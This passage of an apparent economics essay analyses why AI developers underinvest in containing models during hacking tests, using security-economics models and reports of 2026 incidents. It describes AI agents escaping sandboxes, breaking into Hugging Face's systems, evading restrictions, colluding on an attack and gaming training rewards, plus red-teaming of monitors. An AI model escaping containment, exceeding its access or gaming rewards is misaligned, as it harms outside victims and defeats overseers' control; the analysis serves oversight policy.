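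Varian's cases apply to things that developers share. They don't describe the direct harm from an escape, because better containment at Google does nothing to stop an OpenAI model from escaping. That harm is an ordinary externality that one developer imposes on its victims.

Repairing flaws in software that all developers use is close to what Varian calls "total effort", where security depends on the sum of everyone's efforts, since every repair helps everyone. Varian found that the parties in this case always put in too little effort. If they are identical, their total effort stays the same however many there are, although the ideal total rises as more of them benefit.

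The tests that Irregular ran for Anthropic are closer to the best-shot case, because a check by either company would have protected both. Each therefore had some reason to leave the checking to the other, although the missing check may have resulted from a simple misunderstanding.

The threat of regulation looks most like a weakest-link problem. If politicians respond to the worst escape, the least careful developer largely determines what happens to all of them, and extra care by the others achieves little. Varian shows that if the parties in such a problem are identical, the best outcome they can reach by acting separately is also the best one for the group. But developers differ in wealth, caution and how much they fear regulation, so the one with least to lose would set the standard. The group also includes only developers, so its best outcome doesn't take Hugging Face's losses into account.

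Even the weakest-link case is only approximate, because a fairly careful developer can still have the escape that brings regulation. Research on airline security fits better. An airline that checks its own customers' bags is still at risk, because a bomb may arrive in a bag transferred from a less careful airline. Kunreuther and Heal (2002), in *Interdependent Security*, studied how one airline's incentive to check baggage depends on what the other airlines decide. In the published version, Kunreuther and Heal (2003) showed that identical firms often have two stable outcomes, in which either all of them invest in protection or none do. A firm's incentive to invest can approach zero as the number of unprotected firms grows.

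The same reasoning applies to regulation, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two developers each have a 20% chance of an escape, and each can eliminate its own risk by spending $18 million. An escape at either company would bring regulation costing each of them $100 million. If the other developer is careful, spending the $18 million is worthwhile because it saves an expected $20 million. If the other is careless, a 20% chance of regulation remains even if the first developer spends the money. Containment then saves an expected $16 million, which is less than it costs, so the first developer does better by being careless too.

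Both developers would prefer that both be careful, which would cost each of them $18 million instead of $36 million, but neither can bring this about alone. If a developer had four careless competitors, spending the same $18 million would save it only about $8 million.

After the disclosures of 2026, every large developer has reason to expect that an escape at another company might bring regulation, however careful it is itself. This weakens, but does not remove, the fear of regulation as a motive for care. Regulators may treat the responsible company more harshly than the rest, and most of the reputational damage falls on that company. Because there are two stable outcomes, a credible promise by enough developers could also persuade the others to follow, which is part of the case for joint action.

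### Delay in a race

Competition also discourages spending on containment by penalizing delay. Anderson explained that software companies hurry because their markets tend to end up with one dominant firm, which makes being early very valuable. This happens because a product becomes more valuable as more people use it, the first copy is expensive while later copies cost almost nothing, and customers find it hard to switch. Anderson thought that "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3" was perfectly rational in many such markets, though critics blamed it on Bill Gates's character.

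Frontier AI likewise has enormous initial costs and cheap copies. Customers can probably switch more easily than they could with operating systems, since they can often send the same request to another company's model. A lead is therefore less permanent, but a developer that falls behind can also lose customers quickly.

When a developer delays a model for the sake of containment, some of what it loses goes to its competitors. Customers who would have bought its model buy another instead, and they lose much less than the developer does. The delay therefore costs the developer more than it costs society. In the Gordon-Loeb example, suppose that every dollar spent on containment also moves a dollar of profit to a competitor. The developer then treats containment as twice as expensive, and the amount it is best for the developer to spend falls from 12.4 to about 5.8. The total cost to society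 rises from about 102 to about 132.

Making the developer pay for all the harm it caused would raise its spending a lot, but competition would still hold that spending below the ideal. If the developer faced the full loss of 400 but still lost a dollar to competitors for each dollar it spent on security, it would spend about 21.6, compared with the ideal 34.7.

The size of this effect is uncertain. Competitors do not gain all the profit a developer loses by delaying, because customers may wait, and society also loses when useful research arrives late. OpenAI and Anthropic both accepted delays in 2026, so they were able to delay despite the race. But both did so after their models had escaped, when the case for stopping was much stronger than in June.

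### A market model of AI safety

Competition can also encourage safety if the competing firms are the ones that suffer from failures. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (October 2026), by Nikita Tsoy of INSAIT in Sofia, analyses a market in which one company provides an AI model to several competing businesses. Tsoy gives the example of travel agencies using a chatbot that cuts their costs but may damage an agency's reputation by giving a customer bad legal advice about a cancelled booking.

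The model has four steps. First, the provider decides how much to invest in safety, measured as the amount of data it collects for safety training. It then negotiates a fee with each business. Next, the businesses decide how much safety training to add, and finally they compete for customers. More safety data makes accidents rarer, with diminishing returns, according to a formula mathematically identical to one of Gordon and Loeb's. The provider's safety training helps every business, though it may suit their particular tasks less well than their own data would.

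Only the businesses bear the harm from accidents. The provider suffers no legal or reputational loss, and gains from safety only because it can charge more for a safer model.

Tsoy found that competition generally leads the businesses to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Fewer accidents mean lower costs, so each business invests partly to take sales from the others. The provider, by contrast, may invest too little, because its work benefits all its customers but it obtains only part of that benefit in the negotiations. Together, the businesses would be willing to pay for more safety, but they don't because each negotiates separately.

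The shortfall can be large. Suppose the provider has half the bargaining power, charges by subscription, and collects safety data that carries over only moderately well to its customers' tasks (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1). With these invented values, under his formulas, the provider would invest about a quarter of what would be best for the industry, as long as the customers still do some safety training themselves.

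Tsoy's model concerns faulty products, not escapes or catastrophic risks. It includes no harm to strangers, and safety costs money but never delays a release. It also doesn't include a race between developers, since Tsoy briefly considers several providers and concludes that they would lower fees without changing safety investment. The model is still useful for thinking about containment because it shows that a provider that receives only part of the benefit of safety invests too little, even when contracts connect everyone affected. A developer receives no fee from the strangers its containment protects. Unlike Tsoy's provider, though, it suffers losses of its own when containment fails, which gives it a separate reason to spend.

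Tsoy also found that a minimum safety level, whether imposed on the businesses' finished products or on the provider's AI model, never reduces total investment in safety, and raises it if the minimum is high enough. Laufer and colleagues (2025) had found in an earlier model that weak regulation could backfire, but this does not happen in Tsoy's model. Very strict rules cut profits, and may slow the adoption of AI or drive the provider out of the market. A moderate requirement on the provider can increase the industry's total profit as long as the provider's customers are still investing in safety, because the provider then supplies some of the safety they would have paid for together. The provider itself would earn less, so it might well oppose such a requirement.

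Fines for accidents also raise investment but lower profits. Subsidies raise both but require public money. All of these results assume perfect enforcement, including effective audits, which is a large assumption for a research environment that outsiders cannot see into.

The effect of making the provider liable depends on whether the liability is new. If a regulator moves some of the businesses' existing liability to the provider, safety investment does not change, because the provider recovers the cost through higher fees. New liability gives both sides more reason to prevent accidents, but it also reduces investment by making their combined work less profitable. Tsoy found that the added incentive outweighs the loss of profit when safety work can prevent most of the cost. Liability to the victims of an escape would be new wherever developers do not already pay for the harm. A developer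 might pass some of the cost on to its customers, but not to a company like Hugging Face, which pays nothing for being protected.

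## The view that outsiders cannot tell a secure developer from an insecure one

Customers could in principle correct some of this underinvestment by paying more to developers that contain their models well, but they would have to know which developers do. Since a 1970 paper on used cars, economists have studied what happens when buyers lack this kind of knowledge.

### The market for lemons

*The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), by the economist George Akerlof, takes its title from American slang for a car that turns out to be bad. The owner of a used car knows whether it is a lemon, but the buyer does not, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. That price reflects average quality and is less than a good car is worth, so owners of good cars tend to keep them. Average quality then falls, buyers offer less, and more of the better cars leave the market. In the extreme case, no cars are sold,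 even though some buyers value them more than the owners do.

Akerlof's cars are good or bad before they reach the market, whereas a developer chooses how much to spend on security, but the result is similar. In an example with invented numbers, customers would pay $110 a year for a model from a secure developer and $90 for the same model from an insecure one. Security costs the developer $12 per customer. If half of all developers are secure but customers cannot tell which half, they will pay any developer $100.

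| Situation | A secure developer earns per customer | An insecure developer earns per customer |
|---|---|---|
| Customers can tell them apart | $98 | $90 |
| Customers cannot tell, and half of developers are secure | $88 | $100 |
| Customers cannot tell, and no other developer is secure | $78 | $90 |

Security is profitable for a developer if customers can tell which developers are secure. If they cannot, a secure developer that stops paying for security saves $12 and loses almost nothing, because one developer barely affects the average. Once all developers have stopped, the price falls to $90 and none of them gains by starting again. Customers then go without security that they valued at $20 and that would have cost only $12 to provide.

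Ross Anderson and Tyler Moore applied this argument to software in *The Economics of Information Security* (2006). A software company can claim that its product is secure, but buyers have little reason to believe it, so the company earns little extra by paying to make the claim true. Insecure software can therefore dominate a market even if buyers would prefer more secure software. Anderson and Moore added that the company itself often does not know how secure its product is.

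Anderson and Moore also discussed proposals for a market in newly discovered flaws, where prices would indicate how hard each product is to break. That works for software because outsiders can get a copy and look for flaws in it. Nobody sells copies of a research environment, and outsiders cannot lawfully attack one without permission, so its containment is harder for them to judge than the security of a software product.

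### Customers pay for the product

Showing buyers the quality of each car would solve Akerlof's problem, because the buyer is the person who will drive it. Showing customers how well a developer isolates its hacking tests would do much less to improve containment, because that isolation matters mainly to people other than the customer. A company that buys access to a model cares whether the model works and whether the developer keeps the company's data safe.

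Customers could also be victims of an escape, but this gives them only a weak reason to pay for containment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $20 million of containment would prevent $60 million of expected harm, which is equally likely to fall on any of 100,000 organisations. Each organisation would gain $600 on average. If 1,000 of them are the developer's customers, those customers would gain $600,000 in total, so they would refuse to pay $20 million even if they could see exactly what it bought and act as a group.

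Customers may also care about containment because they take an escape as a sign of general carelessness. Jake Williams of IANS Research, a cybersecurity advisory firm, strongly suspected that a control failure had caused the Hugging Face intrusion. If so, he asked, why would any enterprise trust OpenAI with sensitive data again? The legal scholar Klonick (2026) quotes him in *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, among several security experts who blamed OpenAI's controls more than they credited its models.

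If many customers think like Williams, developers must contain their models to sell them. But the inference is unreliable, because OpenAI's customer data and products were unaffected in July. A developer can evidently protect its customers while failing to protect strangers, and a customer who understood this might reasonably keep buying.

### Developers may not know their own quality

The sellers in Akerlof's model know the quality of what they are selling. A developer knows what it has spent on containment but has a much poorer idea of how well the containment works. If it detects no escapes, either none happened or it failed to notice them.

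Anthropic's searches of its own records illustrate the problem. In July, Anthropic used AI agents to search the records and found three incidents. It later reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that this review had missed a set of runs in which the models also had internet access. Staff came across those runs in August and found a fourth incident from January, so Anthropic had believed for about seven months that nothing had happened in those tests.

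Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, which are records of what a model did and wrote. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for closer review by Claude, which found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. This is much better evidence than a clean record at a company that has never looked, although Anthropic was relying on one of its own models to find misbehaviour by its models.

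A developer can also misjudge its product safeguards. In May 2025, Anthropic first released models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone make a biological weapon. The filters did not run on conversations with contractors until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The lapse was unrelated to containment, but it lasted eleven months at a company that considered these filters among its most important.

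Poor detection can even make a careless developer look better than a careful one. Suppose a careful developer has a 5% chance of an escape in a year and a 90% chance of noticing it, while a careless developer has a 30% chance of an escape but only a 10% chance of noticing it. The careful developer then has a 4.5% chance of finding an escape to report, against 3% for the careless one. A customer who avoided every developer with a known escape would be slightly more likely to avoid the careful one.

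This also affects what a developer spends money on. Stronger isolation reduces the number of escapes, while better monitoring increases the number that the developer finds and may have to admit. A developer worried about its reputation could therefore prefer isolation to monitoring, or avoid searching old records too closely. Anthropic searched its old records, and so has more known incidents than it otherwise would.

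### What outsiders could see in 2026

OpenAI described the research environment that failed in July as highly isolated. An outsider could not have learned from this description that the environment was connected to a software-installation service, or that nobody was monitoring the tests by default, although the description was not plainly false.

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of their models are generally too high-level and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. She works at METR, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI models and has had more access to developers than almost any other outside group. If people in her position find the claims too vague to check, ordinary customers are unlikely to be able to check them.

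METR and Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, took part in the main outside investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes its terms. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the records they reviewed came from the last week of that period. They and OpenAI agreed on seven questions to investigate, mostly about what the agents had done and why. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published text except the general scope and terms of the work.

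Under this agreement, the investigators did not assess how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the security breach extended, how OpenAI had investigated it or what the company planned to fix. This information would help a customer compare OpenAI's containment with a competitor's. METR had itself proposed six similar questions for investigations of this kind and was interested in how models behave, so OpenAI was not necessarily hiding the information. But the resulting public account covered the agents in detail and gave very little independent evidence about the environment that had failed to contain them.

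OpenAI was fairly generous within these limits. The investigators were originally going to spend two days on site with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied a broader set of 1,196 transcripts. The investigators concluded that the agents in their records accounted for well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also wrote that the later visits substantially deepened their understanding, which suggests that a report based on the first two days would have somewhat misled its readers.

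Many transcripts were also millions of tokens long, so the investigators had to rely on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the intrusion, for most of the reading. They did not catch it lying, but they were not confident that they would have noticed if it had.

METR's access also depends on developers continuing to invite it. Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that the risk of discouraging companies from bringing in outsiders after future incidents influenced their judgement when drafting, editing and agreeing redactions. They stood by their conclusions and had taken no payment, though they had used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, is much harsher, arguing that METR has too few staff, that it has close social ties to the people it assesses, and that Anthropic could revoke any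 authority it has. These are stronger reasons to doubt how much METR will publish than to doubt what it does publish, much of which has been unflattering.

One example is a second exercise at OpenAI, which ran for three weeks from 21 July. Rein and Kaufman (2026), in *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, describe much deeper access, including to OpenAI's internal code and the configuration of its monitors. They found several new weaknesses in the system OpenAI used to watch its agents. OpenAI received a 61-page report, of which the public saw only a short summary. OpenAI later told METR that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, a claim METR has not checked, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR and Redwood Research Report Gaps in OpenAI's Internal AI Agent Monitoring* (2026).

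The summary was also partly out of date when it appeared in October, because it covered the system as of 21 July or earlier and OpenAI was already expanding that system. A report on a research environment may become inaccurate sooner than a mechanic's report on a used car, because the developer keeps changing both the controls and the models.

METR's review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is the most direct evidence that public information can mislead. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to block or edit the review but removed nothing.

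A customer with only the public report would therefore have overestimated the monitoring. Anthropic may have had a good reason for the omissions, since a list of weaknesses in a monitoring system would help anyone trying to evade it. Fully describing a developer's containment might weaken it, a problem that used-car dealers do not face when they describe an engine.

METR's overall verdict would not help a customer much either. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low, but they attributed this mainly to its models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or training. A developer with poor containment and a weak model could receive the same rating.

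Since October, Anthropic has given outsiders more access. Six METR staff now have almost the same use of internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company has no veto over their risk analysis, according to a Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers could not check them because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR explains that Anthropic did this to avoid helping other developers move faster.

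### When an incident report is also an advertisement

Outsiders get some information about a developer's containment from an escape, but they also learn how capable the model is. Klonick, writing in the legal publication Lawfare a week after OpenAI admitted its role, argued that the company had emphasised its models' capability more than its failure to contain them. In her reading, OpenAI described models so capable and persistent that they broke out, when it could have described a badly built test environment. "The apology doubles as an advertisement," she wrote. Even the help OpenAI offered Hugging Face introduced the victim to OpenAI's cyber defence products. She did not suggest that OpenAI had staged the intrusion.

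If she is right, an escape costs a developer less than it seems to. In the earlier invented example, an escape cost the developer $100 million, and it did best to spend about $12.4 million on containment. If the display of capability also brought in new business worth $40 million, the net loss would be $60 million. The best amount to spend on containment would then fall to about $7.3 million, and the chance of an escape would rise from about 22% to about 29%.

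The developers' behaviour supports only part of this argument. Companies that saw escapes as good advertising would hurry to announce them, yet Google and OpenAI both spoke only after outsiders had raised the matter. They seem to have expected publicity to hurt them. Klonick's argument better explains how a company describes an escape once it has to.

Anthropic described its incidents in nearly the opposite way, telling Congress in a letter that they were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and not as evidence that its models had bad goals. Anthropic later walked the letter back. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) includes it in a list of complaints by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin. Anthropic's account, like the other company's, suited the company giving it. Blaming a configuration error does not advertise a model's power, but it protects the model's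 reputation for good behaviour.

OpenAI's August report also reflected badly on the company, since it disclosed the alert in June, the advice to let the test continue and the absence of monitoring. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, found the report noticeably less technical than Hugging Face's account and pointed out that it omitted the instructions OpenAI had given the agents. Still, the August report disclosed far more about OpenAI's containment than the July announcement that Klonick was criticising.

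Klonick also goes too far when she writes that the models escaped "because someone left the door open". That is a fair description of the Anthropic cases, but OpenAI's models had to exploit previously unknown flaws. Capability and weak controls both contributed in July, so OpenAI could emphasise capability without saying anything untrue. Klonick cites no sales figures, so it is unclear how many customers the story impressed and how many it frightened.

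### What reputation, staff and large customers can reveal

Akerlof thought some markets with hidden quality would survive, and he described institutions that counteract the problem, including guarantees, brand names and licences. Frontier developers have well-known brands and sell to large companies that employ security experts and can question a supplier before signing a contract. Developers' own staff see the research environment every day, and can resign or talk to reporters. On this view, outsiders know much more about a developer's security than a used-car buyer knows about the car.

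The point about large customers is probably the weakest part of this reply. Their experts ask about risks to their own company, and a guarantee in their contract covers their own losses. A bank that had carefully inspected OpenAI's protection of customer data in June might have been satisfied, and rightly so, but it would have had little reason to ask about ExploitGym.

Staff know more than outsiders, but each of them sees only part of what happens. By early July, the leaders of OpenAI's security response had still not learned what one of the company's teams noticed in May. Employees' accounts to reporters of earlier escapes became public only after the Hugging Face intrusion. Staff can therefore tell the public a lot about a failure, but they gave customers no warning of this one.

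A secure developer could also prove that it is secure. If proof were easy, the best developers would provide it, the next best would follow to avoid being mistaken for the worst, and customers could assume that any developer without proof was insecure. Anthropic has taken some steps toward this. The contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026) includes sections on sandboxing during training and tests and on the limitations of its monitoring. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits the company with disclosing much that it did not have to, but readers still have to presume that it did not leave out the worst. Such partial disclosure cannot pressure other developers to follow, because customers cannot tell whether a developer that publishes less is hiding something or is just more protective of its secrets.

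Expensive actions can be more convincing than words if a careless company would be unwilling to take them. Amodei made this case for Anthropic in October, listing steps he said had cost the company a lot commercially, such as supporting AI regulation and putting very strong biological safeguards on its models. Mowshowitz accepts that the steps were costly, though he thinks other considerations forced some of them. The steps are reasonable evidence that Anthropic cares about safety, but the lapse in its biological filters shows that they are poor evidence of how well it carries out its intentions.

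Outsiders could not tell the developers apart by their participation in outside assessments either. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot exercise, covering 16 February to 16 March, on the risk of AI agents going rogue inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part, and all four have since acknowledged escapes. Anthropic's January escape had already happened when the exercise began, but nobody at Anthropic knew about it. The exercise was not meant to check the isolation of hacking tests, so this is not a criticism of METR, but a customer could not have used participation to identify the developer with the best containment. Insurers setting premiums would face the same difficulty.

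The case against this view is strongest for outside experts to whom a developer gives inside access. Two researchers with deep access found new weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring in only three weeks. Anthropic staff were gathering transcripts to share with METR when they discovered the overlooked test runs, which led them to the January escape. Anthropic therefore learned more about itself just by preparing to share material with an outsider. But both exercises happened after the July intrusion, and each developer decided who got access.

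## The view that developers already have reason enough to spend

A developer that ignored the harm to outsiders might still spend heavily on containment, because an escape can also damage its own business. If its own losses are large enough, it needs no further pressure from customers, courts or governments. People who hold this view can explain the failures of 2026 as misjudgements. They can also argue that more containment would itself harm other people, or that the money would do more good elsewhere.

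### What a developer has to lose

An escape can expose a developer's secrets, as it did at OpenAI in July, and interrupt its research. Sam Altman said on a podcast that the intrusion had forced the company to pause training, according to Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). A developer known for carelessness may also lose customers, as well as staff who can easily find work at a competitor.

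Access to capital may matter more than any of these. OpenAI filed a confidential prospectus for a stock market listing in June and was defending a valuation of $852 billion to investors in August, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models’ cyber skills*. A 1% fall in that valuation would cost OpenAI's owners about $8.5 billion. That is far more than Hugging Face would have lost from the intrusion, even if its loss were ten times the $100 million of computing power that its chief executive asked for. When the developer bears most of the loss, the security spending that is best for it is close to what is best for everyone.

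But investors give a developer reason to spend on security only if they would learn of an escape and value the company less because of it. OpenAI told investors that its annualised revenue rose 20% in July, although the public knew of its role in an escape for only the last third of that month. An escape into a hospital or a power grid could also harm outsiders far more than the developer's owners.

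Developers did build up their security without a law requiring it. Booth reported in July 2026 that no laws governed the security of internal deployments, yet Anthropic's security team had grown from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people by early 2024. Jeffrey Ladish, one of the original two, described this growth in a talk but thought the incentives behind it had a limit. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* (2024), he argued that companies had reason to reach level 3 on RAND's five-level security scale, and some perhaps level 4. He guessed that level 5 would take about a third of an AI company's budget, which would put careful companies at a disadvantage.

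Ladish was discussing theft, the case in which the developer itself loses the most. If self-interest isn't enough to make a developer protect fully against theft, it probably falls even further short for escapes.

### When more containment harms other people

OpenAI runs tests like ExploitGym to decide which safeguards a model needs before release. If containment makes such tests slower or rarer, a developer may release models it understands less well. Containment can also delay safety research, which uses the same computers as other research. A developer can limit that delay by letting safety work restart first, as OpenAI did after July.

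Delay could also shorten defenders' lead over attackers. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to match the abilities behind the intrusion soon. If careful developers pause while others carry on, defenders will have less time to use the best models before attackers have similar ones. Altman told the podcast nearly the opposite, that slower development might give society time to strengthen its defences. He is more likely to be right if other developers slow down too. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, told Booth that slower research was worth accepting.

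A more unusual argument is that better security intensifies the race to develop AI. Jordan compared two extremes in an undated forum post, *Hot Take*. If anyone could steal any trained model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, so few would invest in it. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to build a model with human-level general ability could dominate all the others, so they would all race to be first.

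Jordan saw a problem with his own argument. He thought governments could almost certainly steal models from the three largest developers, which should have deterred investors, yet OpenAI had just raised $40 billion. He also left out the harm that thieves could do with a model. His argument concerns theft, so it applies to containment only where a measure such as network isolation both prevents theft and helps contain the model.

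Containment would have to impose very large costs on other people for a self-interested developer's spending to be the right amount. In the earlier invented example, an escape cost the developer $100 million and outsiders $300 million. The best amount to spend on containment was $12.4 million for the developer and $34.7 million for everyone combined. If each dollar of containment also costs other people 50 cents, for instance by slowing safety research, the best amount for everyone falls to about $26.5 million, still more than twice what the developer would choose. It would fall to $12.4 million only if each dollar of containment cost other people three dollars.

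### Stronger walls or better-behaved models

Developers might do more good by spending some of the money on alignment. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators who worked at OpenAI's offices, called focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle," according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*. She said agents will be much more capable in six months and, if they have the same motivations, will try their hardest to find holes in the new barriers. The OpenAI employee who spoke to Booth agreed that nobody can patch every weakness a creative model might find.

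OpenAI's findings support her. In a training run that contributed to the main model behind the intrusion, agents probed their surroundings more and more often, and the training process rewarded some of this behaviour. OpenAI also found agents that came across the others' plans, judged them unethical and took no part. The barriers around those agents were just as weak, so it was their own judgement that kept them from joining in.

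Alignment has to be extremely reliable to replace containment, though, because developers run so many tests. Claude broke into a real organisation's systems in six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic first reviewed, or about one run in 23,500. A model could behave well by almost any ordinary standard and still cause an escape every few months. The employee who spoke to Booth said researchers were "still nowhere near solving this misalignment problem". Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* that OpenAI itself did not think the industry had solved its problems well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

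Spending on security and spending on alignment also overlap, because monitoring serves both. OpenAI discovered how cheating had spread during training by running its monitors over old records. A developer that spends less on monitoring will find it harder to tell whether its alignment work is succeeding.

Developers have a stronger commercial reason to spend on alignment than on containment, since customers deal with a model's behaviour every day. But customers also value some of the traits that caused trouble. Although OpenAI calls the ability to work for a long time crucial for complex problems, it found that agents became more likely to join the attack the longer they worked.

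Cotra's argument is about how to divide the money, and she did not conclude that developers already have enough reason to spend. She called for rules enforced "uniformly and fairly" on all developers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its approach to safety, blamed the company for poor security and careless training, and thought its competitors were not much better. His comments come from a New York Times investigation, summarised in Chinese by 杨 (2026) in *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*. If he is right, developers may be spending too little on alignment as well as on containment.

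### Misjudgement as the explanation for 2026

If developers have good reason to contain their models, the most plausible explanation for their failure to do so is misjudgement. OpenAI had tested the sandbox before the intrusion and believed that it worked. In an August blog post quoted by The Next Web, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that "we underestimated the real-world cyber capabilities of our AI models". He had made a similar point in July, when he suggested that companies were struggling to measure everything their models could do (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI President says rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

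Joshua Saxe, a security entrepreneur who used to work on AI cybersecurity at Meta, told Scientific American that OpenAI's testing was "totally normal" and that the field had worked this way for years. In his view, the testing had not changed along with the models. A developer can therefore end up taking more risk without deciding to, by continuing a practice that used to be safe.

The lack of monitoring on the hacking tests is the best evidence that the company misjudged the risk. It was already paying to monitor ordinary coding work, and would almost certainly have monitored the tests too if it had understood how dangerous they were.

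OpenAI also seems to have neglected risks to itself. Independent researchers told the New York Times that they had found flaws exposing employees' internal messages, the company's code and users' chat logs, and that OpenAI at first disregarded their reports. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that the company acts on such reports immediately. If the researchers are right, harm to outsiders cannot fully explain OpenAI's weak security, because a company that cared only about its own losses would still want to protect its code.

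### What developers already knew

Others doubt that the danger surprised developers. Helen Toner, who runs a security research centre at Georgetown University and once served on OpenAI's board, described an "open secret" among AI developers and wrote in *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (2026) that they had long expected an incident like this one.

Toner's account supports both sides to some extent. A company can expect an escape to happen somewhere, some day, without knowing that a particular test is unsafe. Toner also wrote that the best scientists and engineers still do not know how to prevent such incidents, which makes it less certain that more money would have prevented this one. But a company that expects escapes and cannot rule them out has more reason to watch for them, and OpenAI was not monitoring the tests.

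In December 2025, OpenAI also warned that its upcoming models might develop working attacks on well-defended systems using previously unknown flaws, according to Profit's *OpenAI warns upcoming AI models may pose “high” cybersecurity risk* (2025). Seven months later, its models did this to Hugging Face. OpenAI's statement also listed monitoring among the controls it relied on, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Warns New Models Pose ‘High’ Cybersecurity Risk* (2025) reported. The warning makes it harder to argue that nobody had thought of the threat, but Brockman could still be right that the company underestimated its models, because a developer can foresee an ability and misjudge how soon it will arrive.

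Fortune (2026) lists two examples that were available by the spring. In April, Anthropic disclosed that an early version of its Mythos model had broken out of a sandbox and emailed a researcher, after staff had told it to try. In May, OpenAI said that an internal model had got around its restrictions to post results on a public website. Nobody had told that model to escape, so the May case is better evidence of what a model might do during an ordinary task. The OpenAI employee who spoke to Booth said that related incidents had been happening for a while, which suggests that staff knew of others.

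The most damaging evidence comes from a New York Times story carried in Business Standard, *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). Months before the intrusion, two employees warned OpenAI's executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. Reporters saw the messages, so this evidence is much stronger than an anonymous recollection. The two employees said that no new security measures followed. Pusateri replied that OpenAI takes all safety concerns seriously and has internal channels for raising them.

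The missing monitors therefore look different. OpenAI may have failed to extend them because it misjudged the danger, but two of its employees had pointed out the gap. Zack Korman, who runs a company that sells oversight of AI agents, told Booth that real-time monitoring was common even outside the top developers, and that running a hacking test without it was "irresponsible". He has a commercial interest in saying so, but OpenAI made monitoring of such tests compulsory a month later.

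### Not knowing can be a result of weak incentives

Weak incentives can also cause misjudgement, because finding out about a risk takes staff time and often delays tests. Someone has to read the logs, test the barriers and follow up odd behaviour. A developer that bears only part of the harm will do too little of this work, and may then be genuinely surprised when harm occurs.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer sees a 20% chance that its isolation has a serious flaw. An unrepaired flaw will lead to an escape that costs the developer $20 million and outsiders $80 million. A thorough check costs $3 million and is certain to reveal the flaw if it exists, and a repair costs $10 million. The table gives the average cost of each choice in millions of dollars.

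| Choice | Cost to the developer | Cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 4 | 20 |
| Repair without checking | 10 | 10 |
| Check, and repair if there is a flaw | 5 | 5 |

The developer does best by not checking, which saves it $1 million but imposes an expected cost of $16 million on outsiders. Yet if someone told it about the flaw for free, it would fix it, because the repair would cost $10 million and its own expected loss from the flaw is $20 million. After an escape, its executives could truthfully say that they would have acted if they had known.

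This argument is weaker when checking costs little. If the check cost $1 million, the developer would pay for it without outside pressure. The argument therefore applies better to OpenAI in June, when a proper investigation would probably have meant stopping the tests, than to Anthropic's unread logs.

### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

Internal budgets would help show whether a developer misjudged the danger or had weak incentives, if they came with the developer's own estimates of risk. A developer that misjudged the danger would have recorded low estimates and spent little as a result. One with weak incentives would have spent generously on risks to its weights and customers, but much less on risks to third parties that it considered just as serious. Total spending alone could not distinguish the two cases.

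Rejected security requests would be more revealing, because managers usually give a reason. If they rejected a measure because they thought an escape very unlikely, they may have been wrong. If they accepted the danger was real but rejected the measure because it would delay a release, incentives are the better explanation. The reply to OpenAI's two employees was about the release date, which points to incentives, and to competition in particular. Saxe, who had called the testing normal, also told the New York Times that OpenAI's security was typical of a fast-growing lab more intent on beating its competitors than on strengthening its systems.

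That exchange does not settle the matter, because the published accounts do not explain what measures the employees wanted, what those measures would have cost, or how likely the executives thought an escape was. OpenAI's technical report contains almost nothing about its employees' reasoning, as *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* complains. The outside investigation concentrated on the agents, so it does not provide this information either.

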